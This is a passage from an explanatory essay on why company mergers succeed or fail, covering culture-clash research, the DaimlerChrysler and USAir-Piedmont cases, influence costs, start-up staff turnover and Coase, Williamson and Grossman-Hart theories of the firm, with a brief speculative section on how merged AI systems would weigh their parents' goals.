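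To rule out other explanations, the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and for characteristics of the deal and of the pair of countries that change over time. They also tried to isolate the effect of culture using genetic differences between populations, assuming that these are related to culture but don't directly affect whether a merger pays.

Still, if investors believe in culture clash, they will mark down a deal between culturally distant countries whether or not the two workforces would have got on. The study may also understate the effect, because companies seem to avoid culturally distant partners, and the distant deals that go ahead probably have unusually good business reasons.

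National averages are also a poor guide to a particular company, and they do not cleanly separate values from beliefs. Someone from a low-trust country may value honesty as much as anyone else but expect less of it from strangers.

Cultural distance within one country may matter too. According to strategy+business' *Merging across Borders*, Ahern and his co-authors found that cultural differences also make mergers between companies in different regions of the United States less likely. Cronqvist and Pély, who studied what happens after such mergers, report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that culturally similar companies were about 77% less likely to split up than those with deep cultural differences.

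It is unclear how widely this number applies. The article gives it right after a point about deals that investors disliked at first, and adds that culture plays a smaller role when investors like the deal. The number may therefore describe disliked deals better than the average one. It is also unrelated to the other 77%, which is the share of breakups that were failures in the researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

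The larger problem is how they measured culture. Pély explained in the University of Miami's *In corporate finance, a ‘divorce’ is sometimes the best decision* that they lacked the means to analyse the companies' own cultures and used a regional substitute. They looked up the ancestry of residents in the ZIP code of each company's headquarters and combined it with data on those communities' values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They then calculated how similar the buyer's and target's surroundings were.

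This measure has a great advantage: nobody can adjust it after the merger has failed. But it would give two companies on the same street the same score even if one were a cautious family firm and the other took large risks. Many of a large company's staff work far from its headquarters, and those who work at headquarters may not live nearby. The measure also doesn't capture codes at all, since neighbours of the same ancestry can use quite different names for the same picture.

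Similar surroundings may also be a proxy for how much the companies knew about each other before the deal, since companies in similar communities may be near each other or belong to the same business circles. Cronqvist told the University of Miami that the evidence favoured "information asymmetries" before the merger over later industry shocks, and mentioned corporate culture as one example. If so, some of the 77% may reflect buyers' better knowledge of the companies they bought.

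The researchers also found that mergers between companies in unrelated industries were much more likely to break up. Mistaken beliefs could be part of the reason, because a buyer from another industry may be wrong about what works in its new one. In Blonigen and Pierce's factory data, however, the few signs of improved productivity came from mergers across industries. Both findings could hold if such mergers do no particular harm to the factories but are easier to undo.

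Even someone inside a company may find it hard to tell what its values are. In *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) use a model to show why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and preferences. A company's norms can then drift away from what its staff think and want. A buyer that inferred the staff's values from their behavior in the office might reject a good match or accept a bad one.

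Pay may also have a lasting influence, because different pay schemes attract different people. *Redesigning Teams and Incentives in a Merger*, an experiment with managers at a large pharmaceutical company, suggests that this sorting affects cooperation and efficiency after a merger. A merged company that puts everyone on the same pay scheme will still have the people the old schemes attracted.

### DaimlerChrysler

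The best-known case, which Weber and Camerer use to introduce their experiment, is the 1998 merger of the German carmaker Daimler-Benz and the American carmaker Chrysler. The companies called it a merger of equals, and shareholders on both sides approved it overwhelmingly. Both companies had been doing well, and Chrysler was the most profitable carmaker in America. Within months, the share price had fallen by about half from its post-merger high. Chrysler began to lose money and laid off many workers who had not expected to lose their jobs.

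Weber and Camerer largely blame cultural differences for the merger's failure, citing Bill Vlasic and Bradley Stertz's book about it. Daimler-Benz's management style was formal and structured, while Chrysler's was relaxed and freewheeling. The two companies also had entirely different views on pay scales and travel expenses. As the German side became more dominant, Chrysler employees joked that the second half of the new company's name was silent, and key Chrysler executives and engineers left.

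All three kinds of difference may be present here. Differences between formal and informal habits make it hard to work together even for people who agree. Chrysler owed much of its success to its freewheeling style, so its managers had good reason to believe the style worked, and Daimler's managers could have said the same of theirs. The quarrel over pay may have been about values, or about what it takes to keep good engineers. But Chrysler's staff were also resentful because they had expected a merger of equals and found that Daimler was taking over, which people can resent however similar the two cultures are.

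Chrysler's losses could have come from a downturn in the car market or a poor range of new models rather than from the clash of cultures, and a company that is the most profitable in its country has further to fall than most. Comparing Chrysler with Ford and General Motors over the same years would help separate these explanations. If they did just as badly, business conditions would be the better explanation. The cultural explanation would be stronger if Chrysler fell well behind them, especially where engineers had left. Weber and Camerer's account doesn't include this comparison, and the book they rely on appeared in 2000, before the early 2001 reports they cite for Chrysler's losses.

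On this evidence, culture and the loss of control explain the departures and the bad feeling quite well. They may also explain some of the losses, but the case does not show how much. The case is a weak basis for general claims about mergers, though people often use it as one.

### Is culture just an excuse?

Sceptics have good reason to distrust these stories. Any two companies have plenty of cultural differences, so someone can always find one to blame after a merger fails. Cronqvist and Pély themselves call culture clash the "most convenient postmortem scapegoat" and complain that the term is vague.

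Cronqvist and Pély's own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East shows how tempting it is to blame culture. Microsoft bought Nokia's handset business in 2013 and wrote off almost all of it about two years later. They attribute this to insurmountable gaps in culture and strategy. But they also mention that Apple's phones and phones running Google's Android dominated the market, and that might have been enough to make the business fail under any owner. They describe the trouble at Kraft Heinz as cultural friction between Kraft's devotion to its brands and the relentless cost-cutting of 3G, the investment firm behind the deal, but it could equally be explained by 3G cutting costs too far.

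Systematic studies can have the same weakness. Weber and Camerer point out that researchers often ask employees of a merged company to recall how similar the two companies used to be. Employees of a successful merger may remember more similarities than there were, and those who hated the merger may have left before the survey. Other researchers code published case studies, but writers tend to choose the most dramatic mergers, and knowing how a merger turned out can bias the coding. Each of these errors can make cultural differences look more harmful than they are.

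The objection is much weaker against evidence that researchers fixed before the outcome. Ancestry around a headquarters and distance between national cultures are crude measures, but nobody chose them to explain a particular failure. Cronqvist and Pély also found that deals lasted longer when the press release announcing them mentioned cultural factors, which they took as a sign that the buyer had paid attention to culture. Hindsight can't explain this result, because the press releases came before the outcomes. But it doesn't prove that the attention to culture helped, since careful buyers may do many other things well.

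Companies also don't seem to use the excuse very often in public. When they gave a reason for selling an acquired business, the most common was a "change in strategy", at 48%, and only 17% directly acknowledged poor performance or a mistake. In Weber and Camerer's laboratory experiment, mismatched codes really did cause the delay, but instead of blaming culture, participants concluded that the person from the other company wasn't very good at the task.

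## What do conflicting incentives and integration cost a merged company?

Managers decide on real mergers and shareholders pay for them, whereas the students in Weber and Camerer's laboratory companies did not choose to merge. Nobody in the experiment gained from anyone else's delay after the merger, but people in a real merged company can, because they still have their own careers, departments and salaries to look after.

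A merged company can therefore lose value for two reasons. People may keep pursuing their own goals at its expense, or joining two sets of contracts, machines and procedures may be expensive even if everyone wants the same thing. Value merging would remove the conflict of goals but would not obviously make two systems easier to join, so it matters which problem causes the losses.

### Deals that managers choose and owners pay for

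The "organizational winner's curse" that Feiler and Camerer found in people's guesses about the cost of merging can also affect the price of a deal. Suppose a company trades on the stock market at $100 million and is worth exactly that to any owner. Five possible buyers estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Shareholders won't sell for less than the market price, so the buyers with low estimates don't bid, and the one who guessed $120 million may well get the company for a little over $110 million. Anyone who looked only at completed deals would see buyers repeatedly overpay.

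A careful manager would allow for this and distrust any estimate well above the market price. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) proposed that the managers of bidding companies are too sure of their own judgement to do so.

In its pure form, the hubris hypothesis implies that takeovers create no value and that the target's shareholders gain only what the buyer's shareholders lose. The combined return would then be about zero, or slightly negative after bankers' and lawyers' fees. Kaplan's evidence that the average combined return is positive counts against this pure form, but hubris could still explain why so many buyers overpay for mergers that produce real savings. Among large American companies between 1980 and 1994, chief executives whose personal investments suggested overconfidence made more mergers, especially ones that destroyed value. The effect was strongest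 in companies with plenty of cash or room to borrow.

Spare cash is also central to the empire-building account, in which the manager acts deliberately. Running a larger company tends to bring more pay and prestige, so a manager may want an acquisition even if it leaves the owners poorer. The economist Michael Jensen linked this behaviour to free cash flow, the money a company has left after funding every project with a positive return. *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* (1991) summarises his argument that managers often spend this money on unprofitable ventures instead of paying it out to shareholders. A takeover can also correct this behaviour. When the financier Sir James Goldsmith tried to buy the tyre maker Goodyear in 1986, he said he intended to sell its petroleum division.

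If either account is right, actual company mergers are not a fair sample of possible ones. Overconfident or self-interested managers chose some deals that a neutral judge would have turned down, so the record probably understates what well-chosen mergers can achieve. But managers also ignore nearly all possible partners, and most of those pairings, such as a dairy with a shipyard, would presumably have done worse than the ones they chose. The record therefore probably overstates how well random mergers would do.

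When a buyer overpays out of hubris, the damage is complete at signing, so it comes from neither conflicting goals inside the merged company nor the work of combining two systems. Empire building does come from people with their own goals, but they act on those goals before the merger.

### Lobbying headquarters

Independent companies raise their own money. After two of them merge, both depend on the same headquarters for it, so the head of each division has a reason to spend time lobbying headquarters. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time spent lobbying, bad decisions based on slanted information, and inefficient rules that a company may adopt to limit lobbying.

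Suppose a bakery chain and a dairy merge and save $10 million a year on deliveries. Headquarters has $40 million a year to invest in projects that pay off within the year. The bakery has $30 million worth of projects that return 20%, and the dairy has $10 million worth. Any further money would earn only 5% in either division, so the best split is $30 million for the bakery and $10 million for the dairy.

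However, both division heads want bigger budgets, and headquarters can't judge their projects for itself. If only one head lobbies, that head's division gets an extra $10 million at the other's expense. If both lobby, their efforts cancel out. Each head who lobbies is distracted from running their division, which costs the company $2 million.

Each head gets a bigger budget by lobbying than by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. So both lobby, headquarters chooses the same split it would have chosen anyway, and $4 million of the $10 million synergy is lost.

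Headquarters could end the lobbying by promising each division half the money every year, whatever its head says. The dairy would then get $10 million that earns 5% there but could have earned 20% in the bakery, which costs the company $1.5 million a year. The lobbying costs more than that, so the company keeps $8.5 million of its synergy instead of $6 million, though an outsider who saw only the budgets might think the managers were incompetent.

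Economists call the movement of money between a company's divisions an internal capital market. They disagree about how well it works in conglomerates, companies whose divisions are in unrelated businesses. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) describes both views. Some economists think that headquarters can direct money better than outside investors would, because it has central control. Others think that conglomerates are prone to "corporate socialism", or propping up weak divisions with money that strong ones could use better.

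Two theories from 2000 explain why that might happen. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's theory, the head of a weak division loses little by spending time on lobbying instead of running it. A chief executive who doesn't own the company would then rather placate that manager by giving the division more of the owners' capital than by paying the manager cash. Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales argued that the misallocation gets worse as divisions differ more in their resources and prospects.

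All of these losses come from people who keep their own goals after the merger. They also depend on headquarters not knowing what each project would return. If it knew, nothing the two heads said would change the split.

The amount of lobbying may vary a good deal between mergers. Fulghieri and Sevilir, in *Human Capital Integration in Mergers and Acquisitions*, model employees who can collaborate with their new colleagues or compete with them for headquarters' resources. These employees have a stronger incentive to collaborate when the two workforces' skills complement each other more.

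### Research after a merger

Seru tested the dark-side view on research, where headquarters is especially likely to know less than the people it funds. Researchers understand a novel project's prospects far better than an outsider does, and they have a reason to exaggerate those prospects if they fear losing their budget. Senior managers who expect this may avoid novel projects altogether. The company could then end up with mediocre research even though everyone in it behaved sensibly.

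Seru compared companies whose friendly mergers went ahead with companies whose friendly mergers fell through. Comparing conglomerates with other companies could have misled him, because a conglomerate might tend to buy companies that have already had their one big idea. He read the news reports on each failed deal and kept those that seemed to have failed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. He measured the amount of research by the number of patents, and its novelty by how often later patent applications cited those patents.

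The published abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter* reports that after a merger with a company in a different line of business, the novelty of the target's research fell by about 60% relative to companies whose deals had failed. The number of innovations also fell. Novelty showed no such fall after mergers that did not diversify the buyer. The fall was largest when the buyer was already a conglomerate that actively moved money between its divisions.

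Seru also followed individual inventors. They left at similar rates whether or not the merger went ahead, but the impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half in the merged companies. Most of the decline therefore came from inventors who stayed.

Combining two systems probably doesn't explain this. Companies in the same business also have to combine their systems when they merge, probably more thoroughly, and their research didn't become less novel. Competition for money between people with their own goals fits the pattern better. But a conglomerate's headquarters may know less about the target's field than a buyer from the same industry would, so it could turn down good projects even if every researcher were honest.

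The 60% figure probably greatly overstates what the buyers lost. Seru found no difference between the two groups in market value or accounting performance. After diversifying mergers, buyers used alliances and joint ventures more, and about 40% of the effect came from cases in which the buyer later entered into one. The buyers seem to have moved some of their research outside the company.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) also found that acquired companies become less innovative than the targets of withdrawn deals. But in their data, conglomerates get more innovation for their research spending than companies with a single business, and this productivity rises after mergers. Both results could hold if merged companies cut their research budgets by a larger percentage than their innovation falls.

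Citations may also be a poor measure of what research is worth to the buyer. In *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues found that patents by the target's inventors become 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors after a completed merger. Other companies might well cite such research less often, even if the buyer finds it more useful.

### Coordination against autonomy

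A buyer could avoid some of this trouble by leaving the acquired company alone. Large technology companies often buy small ones for their inventiveness and then destroy it by absorbing them. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2009) examines why buyers absorb these companies at all. Its explanation relies on the difference between cooperation, which requires compatible interests, and coordination, which requires compatible actions. For example, two engineers who both want the same machine to succeed can still build parts that don't fit together if they don't coordinate.

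If the buyer moves the acquired engineers into its own departments, they share procedures, goals and bosses with their new colleagues, and everyone can better predict what the others will do. But the engineers also lose autonomy, which can do damage in two ways.

A merger can hurt a company in two ways. First, it weakens the link between effort and reward. An engineer who works twice as hard may noticeably raise the value of a company of 20 people, but the same effort makes hardly any difference in a department of 2,000, so the engineer is tempted to rely on everyone else's. This happens because people keep their own goals. Second, the buyer replaces routines that worked, which can be disruptive even if the new routines are just as good. This disruption comes from combining two systems, so it would occur even if everyone agreed about everything.

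Whether coordination is worth these drawbacks depends on how closely the two technologies have to fit together. A chip that goes into a larger machine may need changes every time the machine does, while a product that customers buy on its own can stay as it is. Puranam and Singh therefore expected buyers to absorb component makers more often than makers of standalone products. They expected the difference to be smaller if the two sets of engineers already had what they call common ground, meaning enough shared knowledge to coordinate informally.

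They tested this on 207 acquisitions by 49 makers of computer and communications hardware. Computer science graduate students judged from press reports whether each buyer wanted a component or a standalone product. They treated patents in the same narrow technology classes as a sign of common ground. The results supported both predictions.

These results describe what buyers chose to do, not how well it worked. The theory also assumes that buyers weigh costs and benefits sensibly, which is doubtful if hubris is common. And engineers who patent in the same field may understand each other less well than the measure implies. Weber and Camerer's students, for example, all had the same pictures but still struggled with the names another pair used for them.

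Buyers don't have to mix all of the two companies' employees. *An Empirical Analysis of Post‐Merger Organizational Integration* found that merged companies choose mainly managers, research staff and other highly skilled employees to work with people from the other company, presumably to share knowledge and coordinate. This avoids a good deal of disruption, but the disruption that remains falls on the people who are hardest to replace.

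### Staff who leave

Most employees of a start-up have no say in who buys it, but they can resign if they dislike the new owner. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used American census data to find out how many leave. He studied 230,000 employees, not counting founders and the earliest staff, at about 3,700 high-tech start-ups that larger or older companies bought between 1990 and 2011.

New employees often leave, so Kim compared the acquired workers with people the same buyer hired in the ordinary way that year who had also worked elsewhere before. By the end of the following year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Acquired workers were still more likely to leave when he matched the two groups by pay, age and gender. The gap later narrowed, and over three years the acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

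Kim thinks the lack of choice is the reason. To test this, he scored each company by how many of its former employees had gone on to work for young companies, as a sign of how entrepreneurial it was. He counted a move to an employer with a lower score as a mismatch. In the first year, acquired workers with a mismatch were roughly 50% more likely to leave than those without. Among ordinary hires, who had presumably known what the company was like when they joined, a mismatch made no significant difference.

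On this explanation, the loss comes from people who keep their own goals after the merger, such as working for a small company. Some leave to pursue their own ideas. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, suggests that acquired employees are more likely to develop their ideas elsewhere if the buyer doesn't prioritize them. In ProMarket's *When Mergers Break the Workplace* (2026), Wei Cai, Andrea Prat and Jiehang Yu report that employees of acquired companies become less satisfied, mainly with the culture, the quality of management and trust.

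Some departures are not a loss to the buyer, though, and Kim's data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. He tried to limit this problem by excluding anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. He also found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left.

In mergers more generally, deliberate cuts probably account for much of the loss of staff. *Post-merger Restructuring of the Labor Force* (Gehrke, Maug and colleagues, 2022) found that employment at the target falls by half within two years compared with similar companies, and that new recruits are younger and cheaper than the people who leave. *Employee Turnover in the Spotlight* (Dai, Liu and Wang) found that larger savings on labour are associated with higher announcement returns for the buyer and larger synergies.

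Departures of key staff are harder to see as savings. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study acquisitions of venture-backed companies. They also found much higher turnover among acquired employees than among matched hires. The gap was larger for senior employees and those with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in critical executive, technical and sales roles. A buyer might not need two finance directors, but it is unlikely to buy a technology company intending to lose its best engineers.

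Autonomy seems to help. A later version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found a smaller gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stayed or the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. The gap was also smaller for people who had worked at the start-up longer. But a buyer that keeps a start-up separate gives up some of the coordination that might have justified buying it.

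### USAir and Piedmont

The airline USAir had unusually good prospects when it bought its rival Piedmont for $1.6 billion in November 1987. The two were about the same size and had the highest profit rates in the industry. USAir was strong in the Northeast and Piedmont in the Southeast, and they had similar aircraft and the same unions. Yet Kole and Lehn (2000) calculate in *Workforce Integration and the Dissipation of Value in Mergers* that USAir destroyed more than $2.5 billion of shareholder value within five years of completing the merger.

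USAir showed some signs of empire building before the deal. It had a lot of cash and few opportunities to grow, and its managers owned little of its stock. Its chairman, Edwin Colodny, had publicly doubted that bigger airlines were better, but came to believe that USAir had to "acquire or be acquired". While he was pursuing Piedmont, the rival airline TWA offered to buy USAir. TWA's chairman, Carl Icahn, intended to cut USAir's high labour costs. USAir's shares rose 11.5% more than the market that day, but its board rejected the offer.

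Kole and Lehn say that USAir put its own survival ahead of its shareholders' interests. Investors still liked the Piedmont deal, though less than they liked TWA's offer. USAir's shares rose when the two airlines reached an agreement, fell when it looked as if regulators might block the deal, and rose again when regulators approved it.

Colodny had also seen other airlines suffer from hasty mergers, so he kept Piedmont separate until August 1989. That February, the Piedmont Aviation Employee Newsletter (1989) quoted him telling staff that nearly two years of careful planning would make the transition smooth for them and their customers. In the year after the airlines combined, USAir's share price fell from $54 to about $21.

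The main problem was pay. Labour made up 41% of USAir's operating expenses but only 32% of Piedmont's. USAir had planned to run Piedmont as a subsidiary with separate, cheaper labour contracts. The unions objected, and USAir, which had always tried to avoid strikes, immediately gave Piedmont's workers USAir's higher pay and more generous work rules. Staff at PSA, a smaller Californian airline USAir bought at about the same time, had accepted a gradual rise, but USAir gave up that arrangement too. Kole and Lehn relate this to the economist Oliver Williamson's idea that differences in pay between two companies can become a source of resentment after they merge.

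USAir also made Piedmont copy its operating procedures in every respect, a policy it called "mirror image". It did this partly to get approval from the aviation regulator, whose regional office had already accepted USAir's procedures. By the summer of 1989, Piedmont's employees had done an estimated 800,000 hours of retraining.

Some of the USAir procedures Piedmont's employees learned were worse than their old ones. Piedmont had used part-time staff, often students, to push its planes back from the gates, at $6.75 an hour without benefits. Under USAir's rules, the company hired about 1,000 more mechanics to do this, at $18 an hour plus benefits. Piedmont had also flown with three flight attendants on aircraft where USAir used four.

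The higher pay came from conflicting goals, because employees wanted more money and could threaten to strike for it. The retraining and the inefficient procedures came from combining two systems, but once the procedures were in the union contracts, employees had an interest in keeping them and USAir could not change them without the unions' consent.

Merging the pilots' seniority lists created another conflict of goals. An airline uses these lists to decide which pilots get first choice of schedules. Kole and Lehn give an example from an earlier merger, between Mohawk and Allegheny, where the question was whether a captain with 20 years on Mohawk's small planes should rank above one with ten years on Allegheny's more sophisticated ones. Either ranking would leave one of them worse off. USAir's and Piedmont's pilots took about five months to settle their list and needed an arbitrator.

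Kole and Lehn estimate the extra labour costs from 1989 to 1995 at $1.9 billion in 1987 value, more than two-thirds of the shareholders' loss. They assume that labour costs would otherwise have stayed at their 1984–86 share of revenue. But the period included a recession, a rise in oil prices and new low-cost competitors. If these held down fares, labour's share of revenue would have risen anyway.

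A forecast that the investment bank Goldman Sachs made in July 1988 provides a check on the first year:

| 1989, in millions of dollars | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6,110 | 6,252 |
| Labour costs | 2,070 | 2,277 |
| All operating expenses | 5,640 | 6,230 |
| Operating income | 470 | 22 |

Revenue was higher than expected, so a lack of customers doesn't explain the poor result. Labour accounts for only $207 million of the $590 million overspend, or about 35%. Fuel and rents also cost more than expected, and running a much larger airline on outdated systems may have added some of the rest. The payroll system broke down more than once after the merger, and secretaries had to type the paychecks by hand. Labour's share of revenue rose further in later years, so pay may still have been the largest single cause of the loss. But the two-thirds figure is probably too high.

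Service also suffered, and USAir had one of the industry's worst records for punctuality and baggage handling in 1989 and early 1990. In September 1989, a USAir plane crashed at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing two passengers. Investigators pointed to the crew's minimal training and raised concerns about how USAir had paired and prepared pilots after the merger. Kole and Lehn treat the crash as only suggestive evidence because accidents are a very crude measure of quality.

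Airlines are an extreme case because they have powerful unions, high labour costs and heavy regulation. Kole and Lehn compared the buyers in 18 airline mergers with airlines of similar size that had made no acquisitions. Over five years, the buyers' shares underperformed by 47% on average, compared with about 10% in an earlier study of buyers in general. Only 14 of the airline buyers were left after five years, so the 47% figure is rough.

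USAir kept Piedmont despite the losses. Analysts and USAir officials told Kole and Lehn that a split was impractical because the two airlines were by then too integrated. If other merged companies are also too integrated to split, some of the worst mergers will never show up in breakup rates like Cronqvist and Pély's.

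## When does one firm work better than a contract between two?

The drawbacks of a merger matter only in comparison with those of the contract that could replace it. Instead of buying Piedmont, USAir could have signed an agreement with it to carry each other's passengers. The two airlines would have had no seniority lists to combine, but they would have had to bargain over fares and check each other's figures.

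In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) compared firms with market contracts to explain why companies exist. Inside a company, managers' orders replace the prices that economists usually describe as coordinating the economy. A worker moves to another department because a manager orders it, not because the pay is better there. Coase argued that companies use orders because using the market has costs. Buyers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts avoid some of this, but a buyer can rarely say years ahead exactly what it will want. An employment contract addresses this problem by setting limits on what the employer can ask for and letting the employer decide the details later.

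Coase argued that one giant company doesn't produce everything, even though companies save these costs, because managing also costs something, and that cost rises as a company grows. Managers make more mistakes when they have more to organise, especially if the activities are far apart or unlike each other. A company therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the market, or as much as it would cost another company to organise it.

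### A brewery and its bottles

Suppose a brewery needs bottles in an unusual shape, which only one glassworks makes. It can buy them under contract or buy the glassworks.

| Yearly cost to the brewery | Contract | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling over prices | $300,000 | – |
| Writing and enforcing contracts | $200,000 | – |
| Supervising the glassworks | – | $250,000 |
| Waste, because employees take less care than an owner | – | $100,000 |
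| Total | $500,000 | $350,000 |

The merger saves $150,000 a year. But if the brewery switches to a standard bottle that ten glassworks sell at a published price, haggling costs it only $50,000. The contract then costs $250,000 in total, $100,000 less than the merger, even though the merged company would be no worse at making bottles than before.

If the brewery with the unusual bottle also needs lorries and barley, buying either under contract might cost $500,000 a year in haggling and enforcement. Running the lorries itself might cost $450,000 a year in supervision and waste, and running a barley farm, which is less like brewing, might cost $600,000. With those costs, the brewery should own the glassworks and the lorries but stop growing there and buy its barley.

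The rule is sensible, but Coase gave very little guidance on how to work out the numbers, as Jacques Crémer (2010) complains in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*. Transaction costs got a bad name among economists because anyone could invoke one to explain any arrangement after the fact. A useful theory has to predict which transactions will go badly in a market and explain why a company would handle them better.

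### Hold-up

Oliver Williamson's theory focuses on assets that are worth much more with one particular partner than with anyone else. Crémer explains the idea with an example from the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. One oil well is in the middle of a desert, and a pipeline connects it to a refinery. Another is on the coast, where tankers collect the oil. It seems obvious that a single company should own the desert well, the pipeline and the refinery, while the coastal well and the tankers can have different owners.

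The difference between merging and signing a contract is what happens if the partners fall out. Suppose a company spends $80 million on a pipeline from an oil well because the well's owner has promised it $100 million in fees. Once built, the pipeline has no other use. The oil then turns out to be thicker than expected, which the contract does not cover, and the well's owner uses this as a pretext to offer only $50 million. The pipeline company loses $30 million if it accepts and $80 million if it refuses, so it accepts. A company that expects this will not build the pipeline, even though both sides would have gained from it.

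Economists call this hold-up. The well's owner is vulnerable to it too, because there is no other way to get the oil out. On the coast, a tanker owner who gets a bad offer can send the ship to another well, and the well's owner can hire another tanker.

If one company owns everything in the desert, nobody gains from renegotiating the fee. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argues that simple contracts usually work well for general-purpose assets. The advantage shifts towards a single company as the two sides' assets become more specific to each other and surprises become more expensive. People can't foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps that surprises can expose.

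The standard real example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors until General Motors took it over. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argue that the two companies could not stay separate once making bodies required more capital and more specialised capital. Coase and others later argued that General Motors merged with Fisher Body to get closer coordination and the services of the Fisher brothers, not because of hold-up.

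AI systems would have less reason to merge to avoid hold-up if they could write contracts with fewer gaps, or prove that they would not exploit the remaining gaps.

### Why not merge everything?

Hold-up explains what companies gain by merging but not what they lose. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) asks why a large company can't do everything that a collection of small ones can do, and more. After a merger, headquarters could tell both units to carry on as before and step in only when it saw a way to make them better off together, which Williamson calls selective intervention. If this worked, a merger could never do harm and would nearly always do some good, if only by letting the units share facilities, so companies would keep merging until only one was left.

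Many explanations for the limits of companies fail to solve this puzzle, including an earlier one of Williamson's own. He had argued that information gets distorted as it passes up and down a large company. The psychologist F. C. Bartlett had demonstrated this kind of distortion by having 18 people redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing. The final drawing was recognisably a cat. But a merged company can leave most decisions where they were made before the merger, so the information behind them doesn't have to travel to the top and get distorted on the way.

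Williamson later answered that selective intervention isn't feasible, because the merger changes people's incentives. Suppose the brewery buys the glassworks from the woman who owns and runs it. She stays on as manager, and the brewery promises to let her keep the glassworks' profits. She will run it as before, except when the brewery asks for a change that benefits them both.

She no longer owns the furnaces, though, so she can raise her profit by running them too hard and putting off repairs, and the brewery will have to pay for new ones. She would have had no reason to do this as their owner. The brewery can cheat too, because it now sets the price of the glassworks' bottles and the glassworks' share of the overheads. It can make her profit disappear without formally breaking its promise, and she can no longer refuse a bad price and find another use for the furnaces, as she could when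 she was independent.

Even an honest brewery has this problem, because she could not easily check that nobody had manipulated the accounts. She would also have less reason to look for improvements. If she found a cheaper way to make bottles at the brewery's suggestion, she would expect the brewery's managers to want a share of the reward. An independent supplier can ignore such a request, but it sounds reasonable inside one company.

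The brewery will probably end up paying her a salary and supervising her. She then has no reason to ruin the furnaces, and the brewery has less to gain from false accounts. But she has less reason to work as hard as when she owned the business. The merged company adapts more easily than two separate ones and has weaker incentives, so it cannot simply reproduce what the independent glassworks did.

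The argument is strongest when the supplier's owner also runs it. If the glassworks already had a salaried manager and thousands of shareholders, the merger would change much less. In that case, Williamson relies on smaller effects, such as owners paying less attention to a division than to a whole company, and on internal politics.

According to Peter Klein's *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (2010), Williamson's answer is that senior managers can't credibly promise to leave junior ones alone. Klein adds that not everyone accepts this. Crémer likewise finds that in every solution he reviews, including the theory of influence costs, the owner can still act after signing the contract and cannot give up that ability.

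This matters even if the owner isn't selfish. In one of Crémer's models, an employee works hard partly to show that he is good at his job. An owner who can see his ability directly won't hold a bad result against him, which is fair but gives him less reason to avoid bad results. An outside customer who sees only the results would get more effort out of him.

A case study of the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon suggests that selective intervention is a real problem. Oticon experimented with a very flat, decentralised organisation, but selective intervention made the experiment hard to sustain, according to *More on Selective Intervention*, a newsletter post by the researcher who did the case study.

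### Can a merged AI do worse than its parents?

The puzzle's reasoning can also be used to argue for merging AIs. A merged AI controls everything its parents controlled, so it could do what they would have done separately and depart from that only when it found something better. It seems, then, that it could never do worse than they would have.

Williamson's objections are much weaker for a merged AI than for a merged company. If the AI runs all its own machines, or uses copies that share its goal, it has no manager who would ruin the furnaces for a quick profit, and none whom it would have reason to cheat.

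But the merged AI and its parents may disagree about what counts as better. In the earlier example of trees and wells, an AI that puts a weight of 0.8 on trees plants trees on both plots. The resulting 40 trees are worth 32 points by the compromise goal, while the 10 trees and 10 wells that the parents would have produced on their own are worth only 10. By its own standard, the merged AI has done much better than its parents, yet B has lost all its wells. Nothing in the merged AI's goal gives it a reason to leave B's plot alone. The parents would have to write protection for B's plot into the goal, or choose different weights, before handing over their land.

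Crémer also describes a reverse puzzle, which is why companies ever need to merge when they could sign a contract to act as if they had. Royal Dutch and Shell came fairly close to this with their contract to share profits. But a contract generally can't give the people in two separate companies the same incentives as a merger would. AIs that could bind themselves might avoid both puzzles, and it would then matter much less whether they merged or signed a contract.

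### Who should own the printing press?

Williamson's glassworks manager works less hard after she sells her furnaces. But the brewery may now have more reason to invest in the bottles, since nobody can take the furnaces away from it. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a formal theory of this trade-off, which Hart and John Moore later extended to more people and more assets.

In the property rights theory of the firm, two sides can't contract over the investments they make in working together. They invest first and bargain over the proceeds afterwards. How much each can demand depends on what it would have if the talks broke down, which depends on who owns the assets. The owner has the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover.

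Suppose a printer and a publisher both work with one printing press. The printer could spend $30,000 learning to print in colour on it, which would add $50,000 to their joint income. If they parted and he kept the press, he could still earn $40,000 from the skill. The publisher could spend $45,000 designing a magazine around the press, which would add $80,000 to their joint income. If they parted and she kept the press, the magazine would still earn her $60,000. Whoever leaves without the press earns nothing from their investment. When they bargain, each gets what they could have earned alone, plus half of what they gain by staying together.

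If the publisher owns the press, her investment brings her the $60,000 she could earn alone plus half of the remaining $20,000. That $70,000 is well above the $45,000 cost, so she invests. The printer has nothing to fall back on, so he would get only half of the $50,000 his investment produces. He doesn't invest, because he would spend $30,000 to earn $25,000. If he owns the press, their positions reverse.

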